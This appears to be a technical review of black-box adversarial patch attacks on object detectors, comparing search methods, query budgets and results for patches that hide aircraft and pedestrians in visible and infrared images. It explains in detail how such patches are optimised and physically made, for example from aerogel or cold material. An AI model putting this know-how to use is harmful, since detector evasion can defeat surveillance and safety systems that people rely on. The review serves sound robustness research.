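The gradient-based results are a weaker benchmark than they appear. The abstract of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* describes a patch that works against all targets of a class, even when placed outside the target. ColorFD fits new squares to every aircraft in every image, which is an easier task. It beats BADEI on YOLOv5u by eight aircraft, which could be chance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and that some images need several attempts. If the reported rates include these repeats, a single run would do worse.

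On Faster R-CNN, probing lowered ColorFD's success instead of raising it.

### One map for a whole class

Guo and colleagues combine the results into a map for each class of aircraft to avoid probing every aircraft. They crop each aircraft, turn it to a common heading and scale it to a common size. They blur its sensitive regions slightly and add them to a shared heatmap. For jets with two wing-mounted engines, the strongest regions lie around the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage, and the maps for all three detectors look similar. In a new search, three squares must stay within the map's strongest regions, and the fourth can go anywhere in the box.

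On these jets, the ASR on YOLOv5u was 71.57 percent without guidance, 75.16 percent with the map and 80.39 percent with individual probing. The map gives a bit less than half of the improvement that individual probing does, with far fewer queries per image. That query count excludes the queries used to make the map, which required probing 306 jets.

Guo and colleagues almost certainly tested the map on the same 306 jets they used to build it, since all the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 306. A reusable map is meant to work on aircraft that the attacker hasn't probed, and the test doesn't show how well it does so. The results on other aircraft would probably be similar, because no single jet has much influence on such a map, but a test on a separate set would have been easy to add.

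### Searching only the outline

Wei and colleagues search only over the shape of their cross-modal patch. They leave out colour and texture because the patch also has to fool an infrared camera, which doesn't pick up printed colour patterns. They cut the patch from aerogel, an insulating material that looks white to an ordinary camera and changes the heat pattern that the infrared camera records.

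The search starts with a circle divided into n equal sectors, with one contour point in each. A smooth curve joins the points, and DE moves them under three limits:

- Each point stays in its own sector, because otherwise the outline could cross itself.
- No point enters a small inner circle, where it could get stuck in the narrow end of its sector.
- All points stay within a scaled version of the person's box, which keeps the patch on the body.

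Wei and colleagues leave the number of points in an outline as n. Ten points would take 20 coordinates, and most of their experiments use two patches per person.

The population has 30 members, and the search runs for up to 200 generations, stopping early if it succeeds. It therefore tests at most about 6,000 candidates per pedestrian, with one call to each detector per candidate. An extended version of the paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), gives the mutation rule, which adds 0.6 times the difference between two random members to a third. Unlike ColorFD's rule, it has no pull toward the best member. Raising the population from 20 to 30 improved the ASR by 6.66 percentage points, or eight of 120 images. Doubling it to 60 gained only three more images.

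As a control, Wei and colleagues kept the position and size of each patch but replaced its outline with an ordinary shape, such as a circle, square, rectangle or triangle. These shapes had an average ASR of 5.23 percent on YOLOv3, compared with 73.33 percent for the optimised outlines. Their reductions in AP were also much smaller, at 20.73 percent on visible images and 11.65 percent on infrared ones.

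This shows that the optimised patches do much more than cover part of the person, but not that an attacker needs unusual shapes. The optimised outline is the best of up to 6,000 candidates for that pedestrian, whereas each ordinary shape was tried only once, in a position that wasn't chosen for it. A circle might do far better if the attacker also searched for its best position and size.

An experiment that used only infrared images suggests that a patch might be reducible to a few parameters. In *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, Hu and Shi (2023) hide pedestrians with two curved strips of cold material, which look dark to an infrared camera. Three points define each curve, so the search has 12 coordinates. The curves succeeded on YOLOv3 in 94.8 percent of cases, with an average of 67.8 queries. When Hu and Shi tried other shapes, a plain circle succeeded in 97.2 percent of cases with 21.2 queries,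 yet they describe the curves as the most effective shape. The circle may have covered a larger area, which would make its result less impressive, but it succeeded without a complicated outline.

### Particle swarm optimisation and UPPA

Hu and Shi search with particle swarm optimisation (PSO), and so do Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, who make a universal infrared patch called UPPA. (Chengyin Hu, who worked on both, is not the Hu of the BigGAN patches.) Like DE, PSO keeps a population of candidates, here called particles. Each particle has a current design θ and a velocity v, which records how the design last changed. With UPPA's settings, the update is

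$$v' = 0.9\,v+0.8\,(p-\theta)+0.7\,(g-\theta),\qquad \theta'=\theta+v',$$

where p is the best design that this particle has had so far and g the best that any particle has had. PSO usually multiplies the last two terms by new random numbers at every step, but UPPA keeps these factors constant.

Suppose that one parameter is 0.20, its velocity is 0.10, the particle's own best value is 0.30 and the swarm's best is 0.40. The new velocity is 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.31, which moves the parameter to 0.51, past both best values. Such overshooting lets the swarm explore new designs. Unlike a DE member, which changes only when the new candidate is at least as good, a PSO particle moves even if its new design is worse, and the algorithm stores the old one as p.

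UPPA's pattern is a six-by-six grid of blocks of cold material. The search can switch each block on or off and bend its edges inwards or outwards. An edge can bend by at most 0.45 of the grid spacing, because at 0.5 neighbouring curves could touch. The value of 0.51 in the example would become 0.45. If neighbouring blocks share edges, there are 84 edges and 36 switches, or 120 parameters, as many as in the smaller BigGAN latent vector.

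The objective is the average pedestrian score over the whole image collection, with random changes in scale, position, sensor noise and clothing folds. Fifty particles over ten rounds, plus the starting designs, make 550 candidates. This is far fewer than BBNP's 110,000, but each candidate has to be tested on every image.

An attack counts as successful when the score of a previously detected pedestrian falls below 0.5. On the FLIR infrared dataset, UPPA's success rate was 62.42 percent on YOLOv3 and 42.14 percent on YOLOX. Across five datasets, its average success rate over nine detectors ranged from 52.59 to 77.90 percent. These rates come from the same images used in the search.

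Testing a pattern on other datasets without a new search is a better test of universality. The pattern optimised for YOLOv3 on FLIR had an average ASR of 49.1 percent on the other four datasets, compared with 53.6 percent for patterns optimised on each of them. The small loss fits the idea that a coarse pattern with few parameters can't adapt much to particular images.

Hu and colleagues also compared search methods using the same kind of pattern on YOLOv3:

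| Search method | ASR | Pedestrians hidden, assuming 157 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 54.78% | 86 |
| Random search | 55.41% | 87 |
| Differential evolution | 61.78% | 97 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 62.42% | 98 |

The paper doesn't list these counts, but all four percentages match whole numbers out of 157. Hu and colleagues attribute PSO's advantage to the particles' memory and the guidance from the swarm's best design. PSO and DE differ by a single pedestrian, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. The gap between PSO and random search is only 11 pedestrians.

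The type of pattern matters more than the search here, since random search already hides more than half of the pedestrians. Some of this effect probably comes from covering the person, since changing the blocks from the darkest shade (cold material) to the brightest (warm material) lowered the ASR only to 51.59 percent. A plain cold sheet of the same area would be a useful control.

UPPA follows several infrared attacks that search for a new pattern for each pedestrian. HotCold Block uses PSO to arrange hot and cold patches based on a nine-cell grid, and Adversarial Infrared Blocks uses DE to choose the position and angle of its patches. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the position, colour, width and dimensions of a grid, and reports an ASR of 80 percent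 in digital tests. For vehicles, *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) runs PSO twice, first to find a shape that works in infrared and then to fill it with a pattern like a coloured QR code for the ordinary camera. Its ASR on YOLOv3 is at least 80 percent.

### What do fewer parameters exclude?

Reducing the parameters can help a search find a better patch with a limited number of queries. For example, ColorFD with probing hid 36 more aircraft on YOLOv5u than the unguided search, which could have placed its squares in the same regions. Reducing the parameters cannot improve the best patch available, because every patch in the smaller space also exists in the larger one.

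UPPA's experiments show both effects. Straight edges gave an ASR of 52.23 percent and simple curved edges 62.42 percent, so the extra parameters for bending the edges helped. With more complex curves, the ASR fell to between 39 and 47 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that these curves break up the cold areas. But a more complex Bézier curve can reproduce any simpler one, so a good enough search would have found the earlier pattern again. The ASR most likely fell because 550 candidates were too few for the larger space. The comparison may not be exact, since the percentages for the complex curves match a total of 143 pedestrians, not 157.

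Even with the simple curves, the search can miss much better patterns. Hu and colleagues optimised a pattern for YOLOX on the LLVIP images, where it had an ASR of 53.47 percent. The pattern they had optimised for YOLOX on FLIR reached 94.29 percent on LLVIP. Both patterns have the same kind of parameters, so the LLVIP search could have found the better one but didn't. The 36 switches alone allow about 69 billion combinations.

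It is harder to tell how much the excluded patches would have added. For BigGAN patches, a rough estimate comes from YOLOv3, where a gradient-based pixel patch lowered the AP by 12 points more. An equivalent test for ColorFD would use gradients to optimise every pixel within four squares of the same size. Comparing ColorFD with AP-PA or BADEI isn't equivalent, because their patches have different sizes and AP-PA's has to work on a whole class of targets. For the cross-modal patch, the material rules out most patterns, so a more flexible search would help only if the attacker could also make the patterns it found.

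## How can one budget cover placement, texture and size?

The attacks described so far decide part of the patch in advance. ColorFD fixes the size of its squares, and BBNP puts every patch on the person's clothing and sets its size to 25 percent of the person's box. PatchBandit, the per-image attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, searches for the location, texture and size of a single square patch. These three searches share one budget of image calls, so a call that tests a new location can't also refine the texture at the old one.

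### Choosing a location

PatchBandit picks locations by Thompson sampling, a method for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines with unknown payouts. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy rule always picks the first, so it never learns whether the third is better. The ε-greedy rule usually picks the first but sometimes picks at random, which wastes tries on the second. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each option, based on its record, and picks the option with the highest draw. In this example, it picks the first option about 82 percent of the time, the second about 0 percent and the third about 18 percent.

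In PatchBandit, the options are positions on a grid over the image. The method describes each position by four numbers, φ, which cover its closeness to and overlap with the nearest true box, how much the image varies there, and whether the position touches the border. It assumes that the expected fall in the target's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. This is the linear form that Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, analysed. The search keeps two running totals,

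$$A=\lambda I+\sum\varphi\varphi^{\top},\qquad b=\sum r\,\varphi ,$$

where r is the largest fall in score in each earlier round and λ sets how strongly the search initially assumes weights near zero. It then draws weights from a normal distribution with mean A⁻¹b and covariance σ²A⁻¹, and picks the location with the largest weighted sum.

Suppose a detector finds a boat with a score of 0.91, λ is 1, and the first random weights favour a spot on the hull. The best patch tried there lowers the score to 0.62, so r is 0.29. The table shows the expected values of r for three locations after this round. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the random draw, in multiples of σ.

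| Location | φ (closeness, overlap, variation, border) | Expected fall | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hull | 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.18 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Water beside the boat | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Corner of the image | 0.1, 0, 0.7, 1 | 0.03 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The result on the hull also raises the estimate for the water beside it, because the two locations have similar features. The estimate for the corner is almost as uncertain as before, so the search may well test that location soon.

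With only four features, the search can't distinguish a spot on the bow from one on the stern if their feature values match, even if only one of them works. A weighted sum is also always largest at some extreme of the features, so no weights will make the search pick a location whose features are an average of other locations' features.

A more serious problem is that Agrawal and Goyal assume fixed weights, while PatchBandit's texture and size keep changing. The spot on the hull might give a fall of 0.29 in round 1 and 0.60 in round 20 only because the texture has improved. The algorithm combines the two results as if they measured the same thing, and it doesn't reset its totals when the patch grows. Locations tried late will therefore tend to look better than those tried early.

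The theory would offer little assurance even with fixed weights. Agrawal and Goyal bound the total regret, or how much worse the chosen locations were than the best ones, summed over all rounds. For four features and 49 rounds, their bound is about 4^{3/2} × √49 = 56, leaving out its logarithmic factors and constant. That is already above the maximum possible regret of 49, since each round can add at most 1.

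### Updating the texture and growing the patch

Once it has a location, PatchBandit completes the round as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the current texture to make a set of candidates, pastes each one at the chosen location, and records how far the target's score falls.
2. It makes one NES update, moving the texture toward the noise that lowered the score most.
3. It checks whether the best candidate meets the success criterion, and stops if so.
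4. If the best fall so far hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, it enlarges the patch to the next size and builds a new grid of locations.
5. It adds the round's best fall to the totals used for choosing locations.

Before the NES update, the algorithm subtracts the average fall from each candidate's fall and divides the result by the standard deviation of the falls. Subtracting the average is the alternative to paired noise mentioned earlier, and it uses fewer queries.

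An attack succeeds if the score falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. The patch on the hull meets only the first condition. If the clean score is 0.35 or more, meeting the second condition guarantees the first, so the required fall matters only for detections with clean scores below 0.35. The criterion applies to the noisy candidates, so a run can succeed in its first round, before NES has changed the texture.

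The success curves in the paper suggest patch sizes of 40, 60, 80, 120 and 160 pixels. Starting small should help the texture search as well as keep the patch inconspicuous. Going from 40 to 160 pixels raises the number of colour values from 4,800 to 76,800 and, with 22 noise samples, lowers the typical cosine given by the linear formula from 0.07 to 0.02.

A texture that works at one size may not work as well at another. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) used gradients to train patches that hide aircraft from YOLOv2. When patches were a tenth of the width and height of the aircraft's box, random noise left AP at 94.0 percent, and a patch trained at that size lowered it to 37.8 percent. A patch trained at twice that size and then shrunk lowered it only to about 70 percent. PatchBandit enlarges its patches instead of shrinking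 them, so they may lose a different amount of effectiveness, but it probably has to repair some of the texture after each change of size.

### Results on YOLOv5

| Version | Success | Median patch area | Median rounds | Median image calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5% | 8.32% | 49 | 1,079 |
| Shorter wait before growing | 77.7% | 8.32% | 24 | 529 |
| No location features, ε-greedy | 78.9% | 8.32% | 46 | 1,013 |
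| Shortcut schedule | 69.8% | 8.32% | 41 | 903 |
| With EOT | 79.3% | 8.32% | 51 | 1,582 |
| With appearance penalty | 78.4% | 8.32% | 47 | 1,035 |
| Fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.79% | 6 | 133 |
| Fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.70% | 20 | 441 |

Some of these counts are estimates that assume each round takes 22 image calls (31 with EOT), as inferred earlier. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' "queries per success" figures support this inference. For the full method, the figure is 63.26, and multiplying it by the success rate gives 49, the number of rounds.

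The full method beats the fixed 160-pixel patch by 6.4 points and usually ends with a smaller patch, but it takes eight times as many image calls. The areas imply images 416 pixels wide, so the median patch of 8.32 percent is a square of 120 pixels, more than a quarter of the image's width. Successful patches may typically be smaller. According to the success curves, the adaptive versions had already succeeded on 43 to 50 percent of images by 80 pixels, which is more than half of their successes. The median of 8.32 percent therefore probably includes failed runs. (The curves level off at 65 to 70 percent, below the 77.5 percent in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

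It is unclear why a growing patch should beat one that starts at 160 pixels, since both can reach that size. The growing patch may keep a useful coarse pattern from its smaller versions. It may also have more chances to succeed, because every round adds new candidates and any of them can end the search. Giving the growing patch a new random texture at each size would separate these explanations.

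Growing the patch after fewer rounds each time halved the number of calls without lowering success or increasing the median patch size. The full method therefore seems to have used about half its rounds on patches that were too small for the image.

The EOT version adds only nine calls per round, while testing every candidate under just two views would add about 20, so the transformed views can have only a limited influence on the texture update. The EOT version's slightly higher success rate doesn't show that its patches tolerate changes of view, because success is judged on the untransformed image.

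### Did the location features help?

On YOLOv5, PatchBandit succeeded slightly more often without its location features (78.9 percent instead of 77.5) and needed slightly fewer queries. This version also appears to replace Thompson sampling with the ε-greedy rule, so the comparison tests the whole placement method at once. The difference in success could easily be chance. MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't give the number of test images, but with 500 images each rate would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The result makes it hard to accept their conclusion that placement plays a key role in the attack's efficiency, at least on this detector. On Faster R-CNN, success was unchanged, but the simpler version took twice as many queries (353 instead of 177), so the features or the sampling rule may save queries there.

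Location can matter a lot even when simple features don't predict it well. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at thousands of positions in images for a classifier. A 50-pixel patch at a random position fooled ResNet-50 on 39 percent of images. Placing it where a separate segmentation network was most confident of an object raised this to 46 percent. But for 84 percent of images, at least one position worked. Knowing where the object is thus gave only 7 of the 45 points available from better placement. (Across four ordinary classifiers, the average gain over random placement was 6.5 points by the paper's own table, although the text gives 8.)

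These results suggest why PatchBandit's features may add little. Two of the four features describe where the objects are, which can narrow the search, but finding the best spot in a particular image takes queries. However, the best of thousands of positions benefits greatly from luck, and a detector may behave differently from a classifier.

The features also use ground-truth boxes, which an attacker wouldn't have. PatchBandit could easily use the boxes the detector returns for the clean image instead, since it already needs that call to choose its target. Even then, the features refer to the nearest object of any class, so if a person stands beside the boat, a location on the person looks as promising as one on the boat.

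### Would a plain square do as well?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues don't report a test with a plain patch of the same size. This is a serious omission because the attack enlarges the patch after a failure and may place it directly on the object. A 120-pixel square can completely cover any object whose box is no larger than that, and failing to detect a completely hidden object doesn't show a weakness in the detector.

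The fixed 160-pixel patch gives the strongest reason for suspicion. It took a median of six rounds, so it succeeded within six rounds on at least 35 percent of all images, even if the median covers only successful runs. Six NES updates with about 20 samples each can hardly have optimised the patch's 76,800 colour values. Many of these successes probably came from putting a large square of random colours in the right place.

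A plain patch can be an effective attack when the attacker searches for its position and size. *PatchAttack* (2020) describes such an attack on image classifiers, in which a reinforcement-learning agent places one or more grey rectangles by choosing their corner coordinates. PatchBandit also searches for position and size, so its control should be a grey square that goes through the same search without texture updates.

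Control patches have had very different effects in other detector experiments. In aircraft tests by Adhikari and colleagues, a noise patch with a fifth of the box's width and height lowered AP from 100 percent to 52.3, while a patch half that width lowered it only to 94.0. Trained patches of the same sizes lowered it to 5.6 and 37.8. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested YOLOv10 with grey squares on about half of the people, each square half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. AP for people fell from 0.59 to 0.52. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), white and noise squares left mAP at about 76 percent, compared with 55.4 for optimised patches, but those patches don't overlap the objects they hide.

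The effect of covering therefore depends heavily on size and position, and nobody can subtract it from PatchBandit's results afterwards. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because a 60-pixel patch that makes the detector label a boat as a cat with a score of 0.92 must do more than hide the boat. The median patch on Faster R-CNN was only 40 pixels wide, which also limits how much covering could explain.

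The attack's records could provide a partial control. The texture starts as random colours, so the share of images on which the attack succeeds in the first round shows how often an almost unoptimised patch works. MohajerAnsari and colleagues log the score throughout each run, so they could report this share for each fixed size without new queries.

### Comparing queries and patch area

BBNP's budget of 110,000 queries is about 2,200 times PatchBandit's if PatchBandit uses 49, but only about 100 times if it uses 1,079. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say their code is public, so counting the detector calls in a single run should show which figure is right.

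Even the smaller factor overstates PatchBandit's advantage, because PatchBandit needs a new search for every image. At 1,079 calls per image, it would reach 110,000 calls after 102 images. If Lapid and colleagues tested each candidate on ten images, PatchBandit would match their number of image calls only after about 1,000 images. A universal patch can be used on further images without another search, although it will fail on some of them.

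PatchBandit's median patch covers 8.32 percent of the whole image, while BBNP's patch is limited to 25 percent of the person's box. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also describe PatchBandit's patch as having a smaller footprint than BBNP's, but this is true of the median patch only when the person's box fills more than a third of the image. If the box fills 10 percent of the image, BBNP's patch covers at most 2.5 percent of the image.

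MohajerAnsari and colleagues combine the median number of queries and the median patch area into one number by multiplying them; lower is better. The full method on YOLOv5 gets 6.794 in one table and 4.080 in another. The second value is 49 × 0.0832. The first comes from dividing both medians by the success rate before multiplying them. The stated formula would give about 90 if it used the 1,079 image calls instead of the 49 queries.

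The choice of formula also affects the ranking. Without the success rate, the fixed 80-pixel patch scores better than the 160-pixel one (0.740 against 0.887), although it fails on more than half of the images. Dividing by the success rate reverses the order, giving 3.19 for the smaller patch and 1.76 for the larger. In the product, halving the area also counts the same as halving the queries. An attacker with unlimited access to the detector would care only about the area, while one who pays for each call might accept a larger patch, so area and query count are more useful as separate numbers.

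The reported "drop" in the target's score is harder to interpret. For the full method on Faster R-CNN it is 0.075, but 89.7 percent of the attacks succeeded, and each of those had to lower the score by at least 0.25, so the median drop must be at least 0.25. The 0.075 could be the score that remains after the attack, but the 0.452 for YOLOv5 could not. On YOLOv5, 77.5 percent of images ended at 0.10 or below, so the median remaining score can't exceed 0.10 and the mean can't exceed about 0.30. The YOLOv5 "drop" is also much larger for the fixed 80-pixel patch (0.810), which succeeds far less often. The column may contain different quantities for different detectors, or averages over different sets of runs, so it can't be used to compare the strength of the attacks.

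## Why do detectors cost more queries than classifiers?

Liang and colleagues argue that detectors take many more queries to attack than image classifiers. Published query counts support this for attacks that spread a faint disturbance over the image, although much of the gap comes from differences in how papers count queries and define success. For patches made for a single image, the published counts are lower for detectors than for classifiers.

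### Comparing the published counts

Patch-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, is probably the strongest classifier benchmark for single-image patches. In *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) review five patch attacks that use a classifier's scores and conclude that Patch-RS succeeds more often and uses fewer queries than the earlier ones. On the classifier VGG, it averaged 2,160 queries with a patch covering 0.8 percent of the image.

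PatchBandit's median on Faster R-CNN was 177 image calls, with a median patch covering 0.9 percent of the image and a success rate of 89.7 percent. On YOLOv5 it took 1,079 calls, with a patch about ten times as large. The mean could be well above the median if a few runs were long, and PatchBandit also uses the true boxes to guide its attack. Even with these caveats, the results are not evidence that detectors need more queries than classifiers.

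With faint perturbations, Square Attack used an average of 73 queries on the classifier ResNet-50, but between 3,192 and 3,786 on the four detectors in PRFA's benchmark. However, the detector averages include runs that reached the limit of 4,000 queries. An average of 3,786 means that few runs finished early, so it mostly reflects how often the attack failed. The goal was also harder, because the attack had to defeat every detection in the image instead of changing a single label.

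Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran Square Attack on images with a single detection, which is closer to the classifier's task. It removed the detection in 27.7 percent of images, with an average of 274 queries. This average must cover only successes, because failures that reached the 3,500-query limit would alone raise it above 2,500. If each failure is counted as 3,500 queries, the attack used about 9,400 queries per detection removed. The same calculation gives about 1,030 queries per false detection added. Both attacks used the same search, detector and distortion limit, so the attacker's goal alone changes the number of queries about ninefold.

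Universal patches are harder to compare because researchers set the query budget in advance and usually use all of it. Croce and colleagues allowed 100,000 queries on classifiers, and Lapid and colleagues allowed 110,000 on detectors. These similar budgets don't show how many queries either task needs.

### From candidates to image calls

The table converts the main budgets to image calls. Here m is the number of images on which BBNP tests each candidate.

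| Attack | What the patch must work on | Candidates | Calls per candidate | Image calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS on VGG | one image | 2,160 (mean) | 1 | 2,160 |
| PatchBandit on Faster R-CNN | one image | 176 (median) | 1 | 177, including the clean image |
| Cross-modal patch | one pedestrian, two detectors | up to 6,000 | 2 | up to 12,000 |
| ColorFD with four aircraft | one image | 24,000 (estimate) | 1 to 5 | 24,000 to 120,000 |
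| Universal Patch-RS | many images | 100,000 | 30 | 3 million |
| BBNP | many images | 110,000 | m | 110,000 × m |

The paper's main text does not give m for BBNP. The INRIA training set has 614 photographs with people, and BBNP uses only those that show one person, so m is at most 614. The total could therefore be from 110,000 to about 67 million calls. With m = 30, it would be 3.3 million, close to the figure for universal patches on classifiers.

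BBNP's best results also took more than one run. Lapid and colleagues ran it with four population sizes and two weights for the class term, then compared the best of the eight patches for each detector with other methods. The eight runs tested 640,000 candidates in total. On Tiny-YOLOv3, the best patch lowered AP to 23.2, but the average was 28.4. Square Attack and Sparse-RS have only one result each per detector. Sparse-RS lowered AP to 41.6, so BBNP's lead over it is about 13 points on average and 18 with the best patch.

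For the cross-modal patch, Wei and colleagues stop the search as soon as it succeeds, so 12,000 calls is an upper limit. But the attack failed on 32 of 120 images, and each failure uses the full budget, so failures alone bring the average to at least 3,200 calls per image. The paper's pseudocode also scores each old shape again next to its replacement. A program that follows it without storing the earlier scores would need nearly twice as many calls.

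A universal patch can take far fewer calls. UPPA tests 550 candidate patches, which takes about 86,000 image calls if its 157 pedestrians are in separate images. But the search stops after ten rounds, even if the patch is still improving.

### Several objects in one image

Attacking a detector can take more queries because the attack may have to hide several objects. The most direct measurement of this effect comes from Lyu and colleagues' CMA-ES attack, which succeeded less often and needed about 20 percent more queries when it had to hide every object instead of a chosen one. Both averages include images with only one object, where the two tasks are the same, so the increase for images with several objects must be larger.

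The way papers count success can make the effect look much bigger. ColorFD without guidance hid 70.76 percent of aircraft on YOLOv5u, and a paper that counts aircraft would report that figure. A paper that counts an image as a success only when every aircraft in it is hidden would report about 25 percent for images with four aircraft, if the outcomes for different aircraft are independent.

ColorFD's own cost probably grows quickly with the number of aircraft, because each one adds 20 variables. If the population multiplier of 3 applies to the number of variables, as assumed earlier, the cost over 100 generations is as follows:

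| Aircraft | Variables | Population | Calls without hybrids | Upper limit with hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 80 | 240 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| 8 | 160 | 480 | 48,000 | 432,000 |

The upper limit assumes that every new candidate fails to lower the total and that the algorithm then tests a hybrid for every aircraft. This is unlikely early on, since a worse total usually means that at least one aircraft got worse. It becomes more plausible later, because an aircraft that both candidates hide has a value of 0 in each. The algorithm treats this as a tie and makes another call for that aircraft, although there is nothing left to gain.

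These estimates depend on which quantity the multiplier applies to. If the population were fixed at 60, the calls without hybrids would stay at 6,000 for any number of aircraft. Guo and colleagues don't state the total in their text.

Attacking several objects need not multiply the number of queries. A classifier returns information about one label per image, but a detector returns a separate score for each object it finds. If eight aircraft are far apart and each has its own squares, one query can test a new set of squares on every aircraft. The attacker can then keep the best set for each aircraft separately, and the search ends when the detector no longer finds the aircraft that is hardest to hide. This doesn't work for a single patch that has to hide all the objects.

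Navaratnarajah and colleagues report much lower success rates on YOLOv11 for images with several detections. These rates would be stronger evidence, but they are probably wrong. The test used 200 images, so a reported rate of 4.4 percent would mean 8.8 successes. All the rates are multiples of 0.1 percent, and none is above 20 percent, even for adding a false detection, which doesn't require hiding anything. Both patterns would result if the researchers' program divided the number of successes on 200 images by 1,000, in which case each rate is five times too low.

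| Attack and goal | One detection | Several, as printed | Several, times five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, remove | 27.7% | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| PRFA, remove | 17.7% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Sparse-RS, remove | 76.9% | 13.0% | 65.0% |
| Square Attack, add | 79.2% | 17.3% | 86.5% |
| PRFA, add | 55.6% | 5.4% | 27.0% |
| Sparse-RS, add | 88.2% | 17.6% | 88.0% |

Most of the corrected rates are close to those for single detections, which fits the main text's description of the two sets as similar. The 1,000 could instead refer to individual detections in the 200 images, but then it is hard to explain why adding a false detection became so difficult.

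With the correction, removal is somewhat harder in images with several detections, by about as much as in the results of Lyu and colleagues. The number of objects may not be the only reason, because the image sets still differ and objects in crowded photographs tend to be smaller.

### Possible boxes and replacement boxes

Liang and colleagues also argue that attacks on detectors need more queries because the number of possible boxes grows with d² for an image of d pixels, which they contrast with d for classification. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 24 billion possible boxes.

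No detector scores every possible box in an image. YOLOv2 has 845 raw boxes and Faster R-CNN has roughly 20,000, because both attach a fixed number of boxes to each position on a grid. If the image's width and height double, the number of raw boxes grows about fourfold, while the number of possible boxes grows sixteenfold.

The comparison with classification also mixes two quantities. The d² for detection is the number of possible outputs, while the d for classification seems to be the number of pixels an attacker can change. A classifier with 80 classes has 80 outputs at any image size, and an attacker can change just as many pixels when the target is a detector.

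Replacement boxes could still make the search longer, because an attack has to suppress every raw box that would count as a detection of the object. How much longer depends on whether the boxes' scores fall together. In the street example, if each change to the patch lowers the scores of all three boxes covering the pedestrian by similar proportions, hiding three takes hardly more work than hiding one. The search could take many times longer if a change that lowers one score tends to raise another. The boxes cover mostly the same pixels, so their scores probably do largely fall together.

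In the only related measurement, PRFA's sign flip, which is meant to prevent replacement boxes, reduced the average number of queries by about 9 percent. But Liang and colleagues also expect the flip to help by making the disturbances more varied, and they don't count how many replacement boxes appear with and without it. Anyone with a local copy of the detector could count them by recording the raw boxes during a query-based attack.

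Classifiers have a similar redundancy. Navaratnarajah and colleagues note that many images contain several separate sets of pixels, each enough by itself for a classifier to recognise the object. If an attack disrupts one set, the classifier can still assign the same label using another. They suspect that the same happens in detectors and that it explains some of their failures.

### Scores below the threshold

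The score threshold flattens the objective, but its effect on the number of queries depends on the attacker's goal. To remove a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.91, the attacker has to push the score below 0.25 if that is the threshold, or below 0.01 if the detector returns nearly every box. A high threshold therefore reduces the queries needed for removal, as long as the attacker only needs the detection to disappear. It should increase the queries needed to add a detection, because the attacker can't see the new box's score until it reaches the threshold.

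The results on YOLOv11 don't fit the second prediction well. Of the three goals, Square Attack needed the fewest queries to add a detection, presumably because a false detection could appear in so many places that some raw box is already close to the threshold. Changing the label was by far the hardest. This fits the idea that hidden scores matter, but a label change is also harder because a detector can return nothing for an object it no longer recognises, while a classifier always has to return another label.

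None of these papers compares the same search at two thresholds. The comparison would be easy, since researchers can usually change the threshold. Both runs should use the same final success criterion, such as a true score below 0.1, so that a higher threshold doesn't also make success easier.

### Averaging over images and views

Averaging adds the most queries because it multiplies the number needed for each candidate patch by the number of images. In PatchBandit, averaging over views increases the queries per round by 41 percent.

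But a universal patch for a classifier needs the same averaging, so averaging can't explain a difference between classifiers and detectors. It may explain the impression that detectors take many queries to attack, because much of the detector research aims at printed patches that have to work in many scenes.

NES can reduce this cost by spreading its calls differently. Suppose that an attacker can afford N calls for one update and tests n noise samples on m images each, so that N = nm. Let g be the average gradient over all images, s² the average squared distance between a single image's gradient and g, and d the number of variables. If every noise sample gets its own random images, the linear model used earlier gives an expected squared error of about

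$$\frac{d}{n}\Big(\|g\|^2+\frac{s^2}{m}\Big)=\frac{d}{N}\big(m\|g\|^2+s^2\big).$$

For a fixed N, the error is smallest at m = 1, so testing many noise samples on one image each works better than testing a few on many images. If s² equals ‖g‖², going from ten images per sample to one cuts the error by a factor of 5.5. If the gradient varies more across images, with s² nine times ‖g‖², the factor is 1.9.

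This assumes that the attacker cancels out differences in difficulty between images, for instance by testing the patch with each noise sample added and then subtracted on the same image. That doubles the calls per sample for any m. A somewhat larger m also helps because the detector's output jumps at the threshold, so a single image often shows no change. Random search can't save calls by using a small m, because comparing patches on a single image would often select the wrong one.

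### Finding decisive pixels once and reusing them

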